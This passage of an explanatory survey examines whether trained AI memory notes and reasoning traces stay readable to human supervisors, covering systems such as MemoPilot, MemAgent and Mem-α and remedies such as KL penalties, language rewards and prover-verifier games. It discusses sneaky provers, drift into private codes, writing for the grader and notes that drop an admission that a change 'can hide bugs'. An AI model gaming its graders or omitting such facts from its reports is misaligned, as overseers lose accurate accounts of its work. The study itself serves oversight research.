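The parts that the player doesn't see are just as easy to read but much less reliable. The diagnosis suggests that the player lost a hand in the second game because the opponent's aggression was more effective. But the two hands used the same cards, and the player won when it held the better cards and lost when it held the worse ones. One piece of evidence reads "Hand 1: Flop -> Turn -> Opponent raises and forces a fold". This describes the first game, but the note doesn't specify which game it means, and a person who checked hand 1 of the second game would find no fold.

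After the third game, the writer copied another line of evidence but changed one word, so that the opponent raises on the last card after the player "checks" instead of "calls". The new wording better fits the writer's hypothesis that the opponent raises most when the player checks, but it doesn't match the record, because the second hand didn't go that way in any of the three games.

This is semantic drift on a very small scale. One match can't show that training caused it, and repeated rewriting also damaged notes in the visual-puzzle experiment, where nobody trained the writer. Still, these are the parts a supervisor would use to find out why the agent believes something, and the reward affects them only indirectly.

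### The same notes in professional English

To separate the notes' content from their wording, Cai and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from another company, rewrite them in "natural, professional English". They told it to keep the logic, numbers and strategy the same, without adding or removing anything. The player then received only the rewritten version. The scores are averages per game over five consecutive games and 64 runs.

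| What the player received | Rock-paper-scissors | Hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| A true description of the opponent's strategy | 0.75 | −0.48 |
| A counter-strategy by experienced human players | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Trained notes | 3.28 | 2.07 |
| Trained notes, rewritten | 3.12 | 1.65 |

The share of the improvement that survived rewriting is

rock-paper-scissors: (3.12 − 0.43) / (3.28 − 0.43) = 2.69 / 2.85 ≈ 94 percent

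hold'em: (1.65 + 1.36) / (2.07 + 1.36) = 3.01 / 3.43 ≈ 88 percent

The paper's main table gives 2.03 for the trained notes in hold'em, not 2.07, which would make the second share 89 percent. Neither table has margins of error, and the loss of 0.42 chips in hold'em could easily be chance. If the standard deviation of a single game were 10 chips, the average over 64 × 5 = 320 independent games would have a standard error of about 0.56 chips. Every method played the same deals, which removes some of the noise, but nobody outside the project can tell how much.

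The result is good evidence that the notes were not in a private code. DeepSeek-V3.2 had no part in the training, so its rewrite should have lost most of the notes' value if they had depended on meanings known only to the writer. Cai and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the strategic content, and that the original phrasing and structure may account for the rest. A careless rewrite that dropped or softened a detail would also make the notes less useful than the originals.

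The test is more limited evidence of what is lost by making notes readable than the percentages suggest. The printed notes were already in plain English before they were rewritten, so the experiment measures what is lost by polishing readable notes, not by translating unreadable ones. It also involved no human readers.

More surprisingly, the player did far better with trained notes than with a true description of its opponent. Part of the reason is that the player had trouble turning the description into decisions. The human counter-strategies were already advice, but they stayed the same throughout, while the trained notes changed after every game.

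A more worrying possibility is that the writer learned to exaggerate its instructions to get the play it wanted. Never folding to a raise is poor poker if taken literally, but telling a model that folds too readily to do so might produce about the right amount of folding. A supervisor would then read the instruction as a strict rule while the player treated it as a slight correction, which is pragmatic drift. The rewriting test can't detect this, because DeepSeek-V3.2 was told to keep the strategy unchanged and would have kept the exaggeration too. To detect it, people would have to read the instructions, predict the player's moves, and compare their predictions with what it did, which Cai and colleagues did not try.

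### A fixed format and a larger player

In another test, the researchers trained a writer the same way but let it write notes in any form. Its hold'em score was 1.04, compared with 2.03 for the three-part notes. Three-part notes without training scored −0.23, so the format isn't enough by itself.

This is encouraging for oversight, because a person also benefits from knowing where to find the agent's beliefs, evidence and next step. A developer who uses the format might get both better performance and notes that are easier to read. But the test covers only one game, and the free-form notes are unpublished, so they may have been easy to read too. The format also gives the writer a place to reason that the player never sees, and the improvement could come from that rather than from the headings.

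Cai and colleagues also gave the trained notes to a much larger player, Qwen3-235B-A22B, without further training. In rock-paper-scissors, the gain over no memory was almost the same, at 2.83 points compared with 2.85 for the smaller player. In hold'em, it fell from 3.39 chips to 2.77. The gain from the human counter-strategies fell by a similar proportion, from 2.44 to 1.85, so the drop is not evidence that the notes contain a code only the smaller player could use.

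Some evidence suggests that the writer had adapted to the smaller player in other ways. In hold'em, notes by Gemini-3.0-Flash, the best untrained writer, scored −1.26 with the smaller player. With the larger player they scored 1.16, close to the trained notes' 1.31, so most of the trained writer's lead disappeared when the player changed.

Together, the rewriting and the larger player suggest that a fixed reader can keep a writer using a language they share. But models can share a language that people can't read, as the prompted encodings of Zhu and colleagues show. The protection also requires the writer to use words. *Memorilla* describes a memory of eight vectors, trained on the score in a text adventure game while the model that reads them stays fixed, and keeping the reader fixed doesn't make vectors readable to people.

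### Systems in which one model writes and reads

Other systems train the reader of the notes as well as the writer. In *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a single model reads a document too long for its context window, about 5,000 tokens at a time. After each portion it replaces its whole memory, which can hold 1,024 tokens, and at the end it answers a question from the memory alone. A right answer earns 1 point, and every memory update in the run gets the same credit. The 14-billion-parameter version answered 80 percent of questions correctly on documents of 7,000 tokens and 71 percent on documents of 3.5 million tokens.

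The published examples of these notes are in ordinary, even wordy, English, although by the co-adaptation argument they should be more likely to drift than MemoPilot's instructions. Many updates begin by explaining that the latest portion contains nothing relevant, even though the memory has a hard limit. The reward does not penalize length by the token, and a few wasted sentences seldom change an answer.

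One of the failures shows how a readable note can go wrong under a hard length limit. The model was asked where a certain software engineer's former employer has its headquarters. The employer was Tata Consultancy Services, and the answer was Mumbai. When the model reached the company's entry, its memory was full of facts about other firms, so it added the new fact at the end, where the limit cut it off. The memory also held the line "The company's corporate headquarters is in Faridabad, Haryana, India", without the company's name. The model later took this line to be about Tata and gave the wrong answer. A supervisor could have read the line easily but could not have known which company it meant. Including the name would have taken a few more tokens.

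*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) merges the note with the reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model answers several questions at once by searching an encyclopedia. At each step it writes an "internal state" that sums up what it knows and plans the next search, and the software then deletes what came before. The reward is based on the number of correct answers, with no penalty for length. Zhou and colleagues publish short excerpts and use them to describe what the agent was doing, such as setting aside a question on which it had made no progress. They could evidently follow at least the states they chose to print.

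Their study also suggests that enforcing a format through rewards can hurt performance. In one version, they subtracted a point and ended the turn whenever the model misused the tags that mark its state, searches and answers. The model learned the format faster but ended up with an average of 0.466 correct answers on two-question tasks, compared with 0.709 without the penalty. Its longest inputs also shrank from 640 tokens to 515. The researchers suspect that the penalty discouraged the model from exploring better ways to reason. This seems to conflict with MemoPilot, where a fixed format helped. The reason may be that MemoPilot's writer gets its format from the prompt rather than through a penalty, though the two tasks have little in common.

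*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) applies the same single-model approach to ordinary files. One model learns from task rewards to create, search and revise files in a workspace that persists after the model's context is cleared. The study measured how surprising various memory actions were to the model before training, and attributes the method's success to the model's existing preference for file operations. The finding concerns actions rather than wording, but it fits the idea that training on results builds on existing habits where those habits work.

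### Systems that train the writer against a fixed reader

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains two models separately, a memory manager and an answering model. The manager decides whether to add, update or delete an entry and writes the text. While the manager trains, the answering model stays fixed, and the manager's reward depends on whether that model answers questions correctly. Neither model's reward limits the length of the entries.

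The sample entries are full sentences. When a man named Andrew adopts a second dog, the trained manager adds the new dog to the existing entry, whereas the untrained one deleted the first dog. Another entry, fluent but wrong, describes a woman as allergic to "most reptiles, including turtles and cockroaches", then repeats the turtles and cockroaches in the next sentence. Yan and colleagues present it as a success, since it keeps facts that the untrained manager threw away, and a question about her allergies would probably get the right answer.

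They also show that a reward can directly shape wording, though in answers rather than notes. When they trained the answering model to match reference answers exactly, it replied "Yes" to a question about whether two men had studied together. When another model judged the answers instead, the answering model replied with a long sentence that restated the question and gave its reasons. Both answers were correct, but the judge preferred fuller ones, and that was enough to change the style.

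In Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, the developers put some of what they want from the notes into the reward. A 4-billion-parameter writer fills a memory with a short summary, a list of facts and a list of dated events, and a fixed model answers questions from it. The reward is

R = correct answers + valid commands + β × (1 − memory length / source length) + γ × valid content

where Qwen3-32B judges whether each change to the memory has suitable content. With β = 0.05, shortening the memory by a tenth of the source's length is worth as much as half a percentage point of accuracy. The researchers left out the KL penalty to encourage exploration.

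Training lengthened the memory from an average of 3,900 tokens to 7,900, while the average score rose from 0.389 to 0.642. With β = 0.4, the memory shrank to 3,600 tokens and the score fell to 0.509. On one set of classification questions, β = 0.2 cut the memory from 6,500 tokens to 800 and the score from 0.658 to 0.176. A good shorthand would have preserved more of the score, so the writer probably saved tokens by leaving information out.

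The content reward seems to have helped, since the score dropped to 0.543 without it. Wang and colleagues exaggerate in calling this drop catastrophic, because the model still did much better than before training. The judge checks whether an entry belongs in that kind of memory, not whether a person could understand it. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that any reward on the note itself must reduce performance.

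Hy-Memory-30B-A3B is a more recent note-writing model from Tencent. In the paper *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) first train it to imitate a larger model's word choices while it operates three existing memory systems. They then reward it for how well a fixed model answers questions from its notes. More than 160,000 questions cover single portions of the source. Some test whether exact names and numbers survive, and others test whether the model has dropped a "not" or extended a statement beyond what the source supports.

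This is close to a reader test with a model in place of the person. It penalises several faults that would also mislead a supervisor, such as vague or inverted statements, even if no later task depends on them. It does not penalise shorthand that the answering model understands.

The length penalty is also gentler than a charge per token. Each memory system has a rate of growth that costs nothing and a higher rate that incurs the full penalty. If x is how far the writer has gone from the first to the second, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

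penalty = 0.3 × (e³ˣ − 1) / (e³ − 1)

The penalty is only about 0.055 halfway between the two rates, and it is zero below the free rate. A writer below the free rate gains nothing by dropping "that" or "only", whereas the length penalty in the experiment by Clark and colleagues rewarded every saved token.

The writer scored an average of 55.5 across four memory systems, including one it had never used in training, while Claude Opus 5 scored 54.6. The difference was negligible on two of the four. The writer is also much cheaper to run than a large general model because only about 3 billion of its parameters are active at a time, so developers have a strong reason to use trained writers.

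Fei and colleagues keep the reader model fixed so they can tell where an improvement comes from. If both models were learning, a better answer might come from better reading rather than a better memory. Their reason is unrelated to oversight, and the practice may not last. Hu and colleagues describe a general shift toward memory systems trained end to end, and Yan and colleagues call joint training of both their models a promising direction.

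Other projects vary the reward further. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) uses a fixed answering model and a penalty for length, and adds a verifier that scores every change to the memory. *Mem-T* (2026) traces each success back to the entries that contributed to it, so irrelevant entries get less credit. *DeltaMem* (2026) bases four fifths of its reward on how closely the new memory matches a reference version, and none of it on later answers. This ties the notes to existing text instead of to whatever improves those answers.

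### Nobody measured readability

The table sets out the six systems with the fullest published accounts.

| System | Did the reader learn too? | Pressure on length | Sample notes | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoPilot | Player no, writer rereads its own notes | 512-token budget | Yes | Game and task results |
| MemAgent | Yes, same model | 1,024-token limit | Yes | Answers, summaries, computing cost |
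| MEM1 | Yes, same model | Request in the prompt | Short excerpts | Answers, tokens, time |
| Memory-R1 | Yes, in separate training | None in the reward | Yes | Answers |
| Mem-α | No | Small penalty | Short excerpts | Answers, memory size |
| Hy-Memory | No | Penalty for fast growth | None | Answers |

None of these evaluations measures whether a person can understand the notes. The researchers did not test people, score the notes with a rubric, or compare the notes' perplexity before and after training, which would have been quick. The evidence on these notes' legibility therefore consists of a few dozen printed examples and MemoPilot's rewriting test.

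The examples are somewhat reassuring because they come from five projects with different rewards, and none contains anything like the invented shorthand about Doom. Their faults are missing names, false evidence and a mention of reptilian cockroaches. But researchers choose examples to illustrate a point and probably wouldn't pick one that readers couldn't follow.

The training was also short, and the models were small by current standards. Mem-α's writer went through 205 updates, and MemAgent's first stage took about 400. Hy-Memory's data and batch size imply about 400 as well. These writers learned mostly from ordinary conversation or encyclopedia articles, which they could store almost unchanged. An agent that spends weeks on one company's software has far more opportunity to develop its own terms, and a frontier developer can train it for much longer.

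### What users of deployed agents can see

Commercial agents use both readable files and hidden summaries. When Anthropic released its memory tool in 2025, Claude used it to read and write files that the developer stored. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent from the same year, saved facts in a text file called GEMINI.md. A user can open such a file, correct a line and see whether the agent behaves differently. Users can't do any of this with OpenAI's encrypted compaction, described earlier.

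A single product can combine a file that users can read with a hidden summary, in which case the file gives only a partial view. The file might list the user's preferences, while the summary records which tests the agent skipped an hour earlier. The summary is likely to matter more for supervising a long task.

Companies' public statements about legibility, such as Google DeepMind's about Gemini 4 Argon, mostly concern reasoning traces. They may not apply to summaries, because a developer may train traces and summaries with different rewards. Composer's note about Doom is more useful evidence here, but it is a single example chosen by Composer's developer.

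## Penalties and rewards for plain language during training

MemoPilot, MemAgent and the other trained memory systems gave their writers no credit for notes that people can follow. A developer can add such credit to the training score. In its general form, the score for a note is

score = task reward + λ × legibility − β × distance

The task reward measures how well the reader does later. Legibility is a score for the note itself, which a formula, a model or a person can give. Distance is the KL term for a single note, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained writer to its probability under the reference model. The weights λ and β determine how much task performance the developer will give up for legibility and for staying close to the reference model.

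This example adds a third note, which reads "Work carefully and check everything," to the plain note and the shorthand note about Doom. All the numbers are invented, with β = 0.001.

| Note | Task reward | Legibility | Distance | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.86 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.855 | **0.945** | 5.355 |
| Shorthand | 0.90 | 0.2 | 25 | **0.875** | 0.895 | 1.875 |
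| "Work carefully…" | 0.50 | 1.0 | 5 | 0.495 | 0.595 | **5.495** |

When λ, the weight on legibility, is zero, the shorthand scores highest because it helps the reader slightly more. The plain note scores higher than the shorthand once λ exceeds 0.02 / 0.7, or about 0.03. Above 3.6, the empty note scores highest, because it is perfectly clear and the task hardly counts.

A small weight is most effective where wording makes no difference to the task. If the plain note and the shorthand led to the same result, any positive weight λ would favour the plain one, and the reader would lose nothing. Sullivan and Koller's theorem that a cap on drift also caps reward doesn't rule this out. But this assumes that the legibility score is accurate, and every score researchers have tried can be high for a note that people can't use.

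### What a KL penalty holds in place

A KL penalty lowers the writer's score for moving away from the reference model, whatever the reason. By the balance formula from Clark and colleagues' length experiment, if one note's reward is Δ higher than another's, the ratio of the first note's probability to the second's ends up exp(Δ/β) times what it was under the reference model.

Suppose a poker writer has discovered that its opponent folds to large bets, and including this fact raises the reward by 0.05. Suppose some private abbreviation happens to raise the reward by the same amount. With β = 0.04, as in that experiment, both become about 3.5 times more likely. Raising β to make the abbreviation less likely would also make the writer less likely to include the discovery, by the same factor.

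With β = 0.001 the factor is e⁵⁰, so the penalty barely restrains the model, and only the length of training limits how far it changes. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this value for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that it trained with rewards for right answers and correct formatting. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training took 10,400 steps, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. The penalty could therefore slow the change in the model's language but not limit how far it went. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

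A stronger penalty with a fixed reference would have done more, but a change of meaning can still incur very little penalty. Suppose the reference model would call a broken module "faulty" 99 times in 100 and "sound" once. A writer that always calls it "sound" adds log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence. That lowers the reward by 0.0046 points at β = 0.001 and by only 0.18 at β = 0.04, while a success adds a whole point. This may be why the KL penalty in Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game improved fluency more than human understanding.

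### A translation game through English

Another option is to reward text to which a separate language model assigns a high probability. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), which first described structural and semantic drift, tested this with two small translation networks. The first translated a French sentence into English, and the second translated that English into German. The first network's reward was the probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, so nothing in the task required the intermediate text to be English. The second network also kept learning, so the two could adapt to each other.

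The sentences were photo captions with human translations in all three languages, so the researchers could score the English step and the German result separately. They used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one.

They tried two additions to the reward. One was the probability of the English message under a language model, which rewards fluency. The other came from a model trained to match captions with photographs, and it rewarded messages from which that model could pick out the right picture. The researchers called this grounding. With both additions, the reward was

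R = log p(German | message) + β₁ log p(message) + β₂ log p(picture | message)

| Training | English step | German result |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary translation | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second network learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward and grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward and fluency | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task reward, fluency and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |

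Training with the task reward alone improved the German by 8 points and cut the English score by more than half. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first network sent "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table", and the second still produced the German word for "man" from that message. In one run the pair began using "punk" for "child", though no training text used the word that way. "Punk" appeared in the messages for 15 of the 35 captions whose human translation contained "child".

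The fluency reward brought back much of the English, but it led to safe, common words. The new message for the man in the black jacket was "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by a stray quotation mark, with the colour left out. Adjectives were also lost across a separate set of sentences. Messages contained 32 percent of the adjectives in the human translations with the task reward alone, but only 21 percent when fluency was added. Grounding raised the figure to 33 percent and restored the word "black" to the description of the jacket.

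The two additions worked better together because each made up for a weakness in the other. A fluency score doesn't measure whether a sentence is about the right thing. Lee and colleagues point out that a pair of agents could satisfy it by using "democracy is a political system" as their code for two elephants and a lion. Grounding alone does little to make the messages fluent, because a picture-matching model can work from a list of nouns, and the English score hardly rose. With both, the first network had to put the content into something close to English.

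The choice of fluency model also mattered. The model in the table was trained on Wikipedia articles. With a model trained on picture captions, the English score with grounding reached 26.24, close to the original 27.18. A fluency score for an agent's notes would probably also work better if the scoring model were trained on engineers' handover notes instead of an encyclopedia.

More surprisingly, both additions improved the German translations, so making the messages readable did not hurt the agents' performance. The researchers suggest that the additions kept the first network from exploring poor private codes. That benefit may be smaller for a large language model, which starts with much better English and drifts less. The researchers also judged readability only by the messages' overlap with human translations, without testing whether people could understand them.

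Notes seldom come with a picture, but the original record could serve the same purpose. A separate model would read the note and try to pick out the record it describes from several. The agent could pass this test by copying a rare file name into an otherwise useless note, so the records would need to differ in the details a supervisor cares about.

### DeepSeek-R1's reward for keeping to one language

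After R1-Zero, DeepSeek's developers added a simpler score to the training of R1:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

A 200-word trace with 30 words in Chinese would earn 0.85 if the target language is English. The developers added this number directly to the rest of the reward for both reasoning problems and general requests.

*DeepSeek-R1* measures the effect of the language reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The model's reasoning traces mixed languages more and more as training went on without the reward, but stayed consistent with it. Scores with the reward were comparable on a maths benchmark and slightly lower on a coding benchmark, a loss the paper charts but doesn't quantify. The developers accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

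Blocking English in QwQ's output did more harm on some maths problems, perhaps because a model blocked after training, unlike one trained with a language reward, has no time to find other ways to express what it would have said in the blocked language.

The reward addresses a real effect of training on results. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that under GRPO, a model reasoning in another language reverts to the one that dominated its early training, and that performance in languages with little training text gets much worse. A supervisor who works in such a language could become unable to read the notes, even if they were in ordinary English.

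The word share is a very weak measure of legibility, though. A trace of English words in random order gets a perfect score, and so does one that uses "sound" to mean "faulty". A model can also raise its score by adding English filler to a note that mixes languages. R1's traces were more readable than R1-Zero's, but the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the reward, because the developers had first trained R1 on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning.

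### Training against a weaker checker

A *reader score* rewards the writer when a person or model uses the text to reach the right conclusion. It is harder to satisfy with empty or scrambled text. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) built such a score for solutions to school maths problems, using GPT-4-family models.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) summarizes a study in which researchers first rewarded a model only for right answers. Accuracy rose, but the model started to solve each problem in several ways at once, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct. The researchers used a small KL penalty in all their runs, but it did not prevent this. They then gave solutions to contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether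 each one was right. According to the summary, people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model.

The remedy involves a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover writes solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect ones that the verifier finds convincing.
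3. The new solutions, including the successful tricks, go into the verifier's next round of training, so the same trick stops working.

By the end, contractors judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as they had judged those of the original model, which had learned from human-written maths. The prover was much better at maths than the original model, but not as good as a model trained only for right answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the prover solved 60 percent of problems and the model trained only for right answers solved 80 percent. OpenAI says the prover achieved half of the possible improvement, which would mean that the original model solved about 40 percent. The 20-point gap between the prover and the model trained only for right answers is the best-known estimate of the accuracy lost by training for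 legibility, which Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

A model has to judge the texts in place of people because there are too many of them. R1-Zero's training scored 512 outputs at each of its 10,400 steps. A person spending 45 seconds on each output would need about 66,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 human judgements and used them only to check the results.

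Writing for a small model also helped people, but the benefit depended on the model's size. The verifier that worked had taken about a thousandth of the prover's computing power to train. With a verifier ten times smaller, the prover produced filler such as "Let us introduce some useful notations to explain about some useful labels". Asked for the age of a girl's father, it concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. The researchers can't rule out that poor settings caused these two failures. Still, the second suggests that scoring an agent's notes with another copy of the agent could leave them hard for people to read.

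Maths solutions are also easier to score than notes, because the verifier has the problem and the trainer knows the right answer. A supervisor who reads the note "Old logs deleted, Priya OK this week" has no problem statement to read it against and no answer key showing what Priya agreed to.

### Lower costs in later studies

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their estimate was too pessimistic because they had required one text to serve as both the model's working and its explanation to a reader. They suggested giving the two jobs to separate models. Kim and Lee did so with much smaller models. They trained a solver based on Llama 2 only to get correct answers, and it got 57.0 percent of school maths problems right. They then trained a translator to rewrite the solutions in a form that a small verifier could check, while keeping the solver's answers. The translated solutions were right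 56.9 percent of the time. A single model trained to be both correct and convincing was right only 22.3 percent of the time.

That gap probably overstates the benefit of separation. The single model had to write its proof without any working beforehand, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain much of its poor score. They did not test the translations on people. The translator kept the solver's final answer in 99.8 percent of cases, but the training did not require it to keep the solver's reasons.

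Other researchers kept a single text and found little or no downside. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut each of a model's reasoning traces at a random point between 30 and 90 percent of the way through. A smaller, fixed model continued from there, and the first model earned a reward if the continuation reached the right answer. This reward counted ten times as much as the reward for the first model's own answer.

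A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained as the writer with a 3-billion-parameter model as the reader, averaged 77.0 percent accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 76.2 percent under ordinary training. That difference is too small to mean much, since the ordinary model scored 76.8 percent in another of the paper's comparisons. On easier school problems, accuracy was 92.0 percent, compared with 89.4 percent. There is no sign of a 20-point loss. Each training step took about 7 percent more computation.

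The results were worse in two other arrangements. With a Llama model as the reader for the Qwen writer, accuracy fell to 74.0 percent. With Llama models in both roles, it was 45.0 percent, compared with 50.0 under ordinary training, although the reader reward beat ordinary training when the model gave 64 answers and the most common one counted. The reward therefore lowered accuracy least when writer and reader were both Qwen models. A person is presumably much less like a Qwen model than a Llama model is, and nobody tested the traces on people.

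In Yu and colleagues' puzzle experiments, traces became less sufficient under training on answers alone. The researchers also tried rewarding traces that passed their sufficiency test, which a trace passes if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same conclusion with and without the question. They added a second reward for traces that the trained model's own answer depends on. With both rewards, accuracy matched that of ordinary training, and the traces became more sufficient and more important to the answer.

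With longer training, a model might learn to exploit a gap in their sufficiency score. The score checks whether the two conclusions agree, not whether they are right, so a trace that only restates the question could get the point without any reasoning. A memory writer could similarly copy its record into the note, which a supervisor could still read but which would no longer be a summary.

These studies differ too much to average their losses. The 20-point loss comes from a demanding game against an adversary, with human checks at the end, while studies with cooperative readers, small models and no human checks found near-zero losses. A score that is easier to satisfy will naturally cause a smaller loss, which may explain some of the difference.

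### Ranking models by how much they help a weaker one

If training on results makes text harder to follow, the strongest models might be the least legible. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) examined this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, using 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models. The problems came from competition maths, graduate-level science and the logic puzzles in a law school admissions test.

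They gave two weak models, with about 1 and 4 billion parameters, a problem and the opening part of a strong model's trace. They repeated this with longer and longer openings and recorded how often the weak models got the answer right. The main score, *transfer utility*, is the average over all lengths:

transfer utility = (1/n) × Σ (weak models' accuracy with the first x percent of the trace)

If the weak models were right 20 percent of the time with a quarter of the trace, 40 percent with half, 60 percent with three quarters and 90 percent with all of it, the score would be 52.5 percent. The researchers used only problems that all the strong models had solved, so a weak model's failure couldn't be due to a wrong trace.

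A trace could do well on this score by giving away the answer in its opening line. A companion score therefore measures how evenly the help is spread. If h(x) is the share of traces for which the weak model first succeeds at point x, then

evenness = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log(number of points)

This value is 0 if the weak model always first succeeds at the same point and 1 if its first successes are spread evenly over the whole trace. In the table, a rank of 1 is best.

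| Model | Accuracy | Transfer utility, rank | Evenness, rank | Shortness, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 12 |
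| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models tend to have less useful traces, and report a correlation of −0.39. The table supports this only weakly. GPT-OSS-120B is the most accurate model and ranks next to last on transfer, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are close behind it in accuracy and rank first and third. Across the 12 models, the correlation between overall accuracy rank and transfer rank is only about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance. All 12 models are much less capable than the current leading models. The companies that run the leading closed models mostly show users summaries of the reasoning, which can't be scored in the same way.

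Transfer utility correlates more strongly with trace length (0.68) than with accuracy. OpenReasoning-32B used 5,716 tokens on average, and Gemma-3-12B used 686. The ranking stays broadly similar after a statistical correction for length, so the score doesn't only measure wordiness. But a developer who rewarded notes for a high score would also encourage longer notes, which would work against any limit on their size.

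The researchers also tested whether traces with high transfer utility are easier to supervise, by having weak models judge whether traces were correct, including some with planted errors. On maths, the weak models raised far fewer false alarms on high-scoring traces and caught more of the real errors. On the logic puzzles, they raised fewer false alarms but caught no more errors. On the science questions, the advantage disappeared after the correction for length, probably because a weak model can redo a calculation but can't check a fact it doesn't know. Much of what agents put in their notes is facts of this kind, such as which file they changed and who gave permission.

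### Writing for the grader

Any score for how text reads encourages a model to write whatever scores well. DeepSeek's developers saw this when they used a model trained to judge helpfulness to score R1. As training went on, R1's helpfulness scores kept rising while its results on programming contests fell, so the developers used such rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

Kirchner and colleagues tried rewarding the prover only for being convincing. They had to stop each round when fewer than a fifth of its answers were still correct, and contractors became no better at judging its solutions, although the researchers regard that human test as flawed. Even their successful reward can penalize a correct solution more than a wrong one. In the helpful role, a solution that the verifier finds more convincing than average gains the amount by which it exceeds the average if it is correct,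 and loses that amount if it is wrong. Any other solution loses a full point. A wrong solution half a point above the average therefore loses 0.5, while a correct but unconvincing one loses 1. The researchers chose this rule because training went worse when the reward put correctness first.

Using an existing reward model as the judge wouldn't solve the problem. Roytburg and colleagues tested three models that developers use to reward good answers, and found almost no relation between their scores and transfer utility. Training with such scores would push the model being trained toward whatever the judge favors, without making its writing more legible.

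In notes, omission is a more serious danger than filler. Composer's note on Doom admitted that the agent's change to the simulator "can hide bugs". A judge who wants clear, professional notes might well score a version without that admission higher, and after enough training the writer would stop including it. Kirchner and colleagues similarly warn that training pressure on a model's reasoning could make deception worse, because the model may learn to hide what it intends.

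One reply is that a developer can score the wording without scoring the thoughts. DeepSeek's language reward comes close to this. "I deleted the user's backup" and "I saved the user's backup" are both entirely in English, so both earn full marks, and the agent gains nothing by reporting the nicer event. Such pairs are a simple test for any legibility score. A fluency score would probably fail it, because agents save files more often than they delete them and its language model would assign the deletion a lower probability. A verifier that rewards convincing text would also fail, since it is meant to respond to content.

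There is little evidence for the reply. *DeepSeek-R1* shows that a reward on wording can keep a model's reasoning in one language with a small loss in performance. It doesn't report whether the traces became less candid, and a model that could express some thought only in Chinese might have left it out. The studies by Yu and colleagues and by Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues measured accuracy and usefulness to another model, not candour. The language reward also avoids judging thoughts largely because it measures only which language the words are in. A score that detected private meanings would have to take the note's content into account.

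A reader score can penalize omissions if the questions come from the original record and not from the note. Hy-Memory's training does something similar by having a fixed model answer questions about single portions of the source. For the Doom note, one question could be which of the user's files the agent changed and what might go wrong as a result. A writer that left out the admission would lose points, however polished the rest of the note was. Over thousands of updates, the writer would still learn which subjects the questions cover, so the developer would have to keep some subjects out of training and use them only to check the finished writer.

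## Rewriting notes in plain words before they are read back

Rewards for plain language try to change what the writer produces. A developer can also leave the writer alone and change its text afterwards. In this design, the writer drafts a note, a *paraphraser* (a separate model) rewrites it in ordinary language, and the software stores only the rewritten version. The reader never sees the writer's own words, and neither does the writer when it next updates the note. The loop becomes

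mₜ = G(eₜ, m′ₜ₋₁), m′ₜ = P(mₜ)

where eₜ is the latest record, G the writer, mₜ its draft, P the paraphraser and m′ₜ the note that the software keeps.

Researchers first paraphrased reasoning traces as a test. If a model's answers get worse when someone rewords its reasoning, something in the original wording mattered. In their November 2024 post *Why don't we just... shoggoth+face+paraphraser?*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Abram Demski proposed making the paraphraser a permanent part of the system. The "shoggoth" is the model that does the reasoning, the "face" is a separate model that writes the answer for the user, and the paraphraser rewords what passes between them. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), a paper on reasoning traces, cited the post within about two months.

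### Who reads the rewritten version

A paraphraser can serve three purposes, depending on who reads its output and when.

| Use | The supervisor reads | The agent reads | Training rewards |
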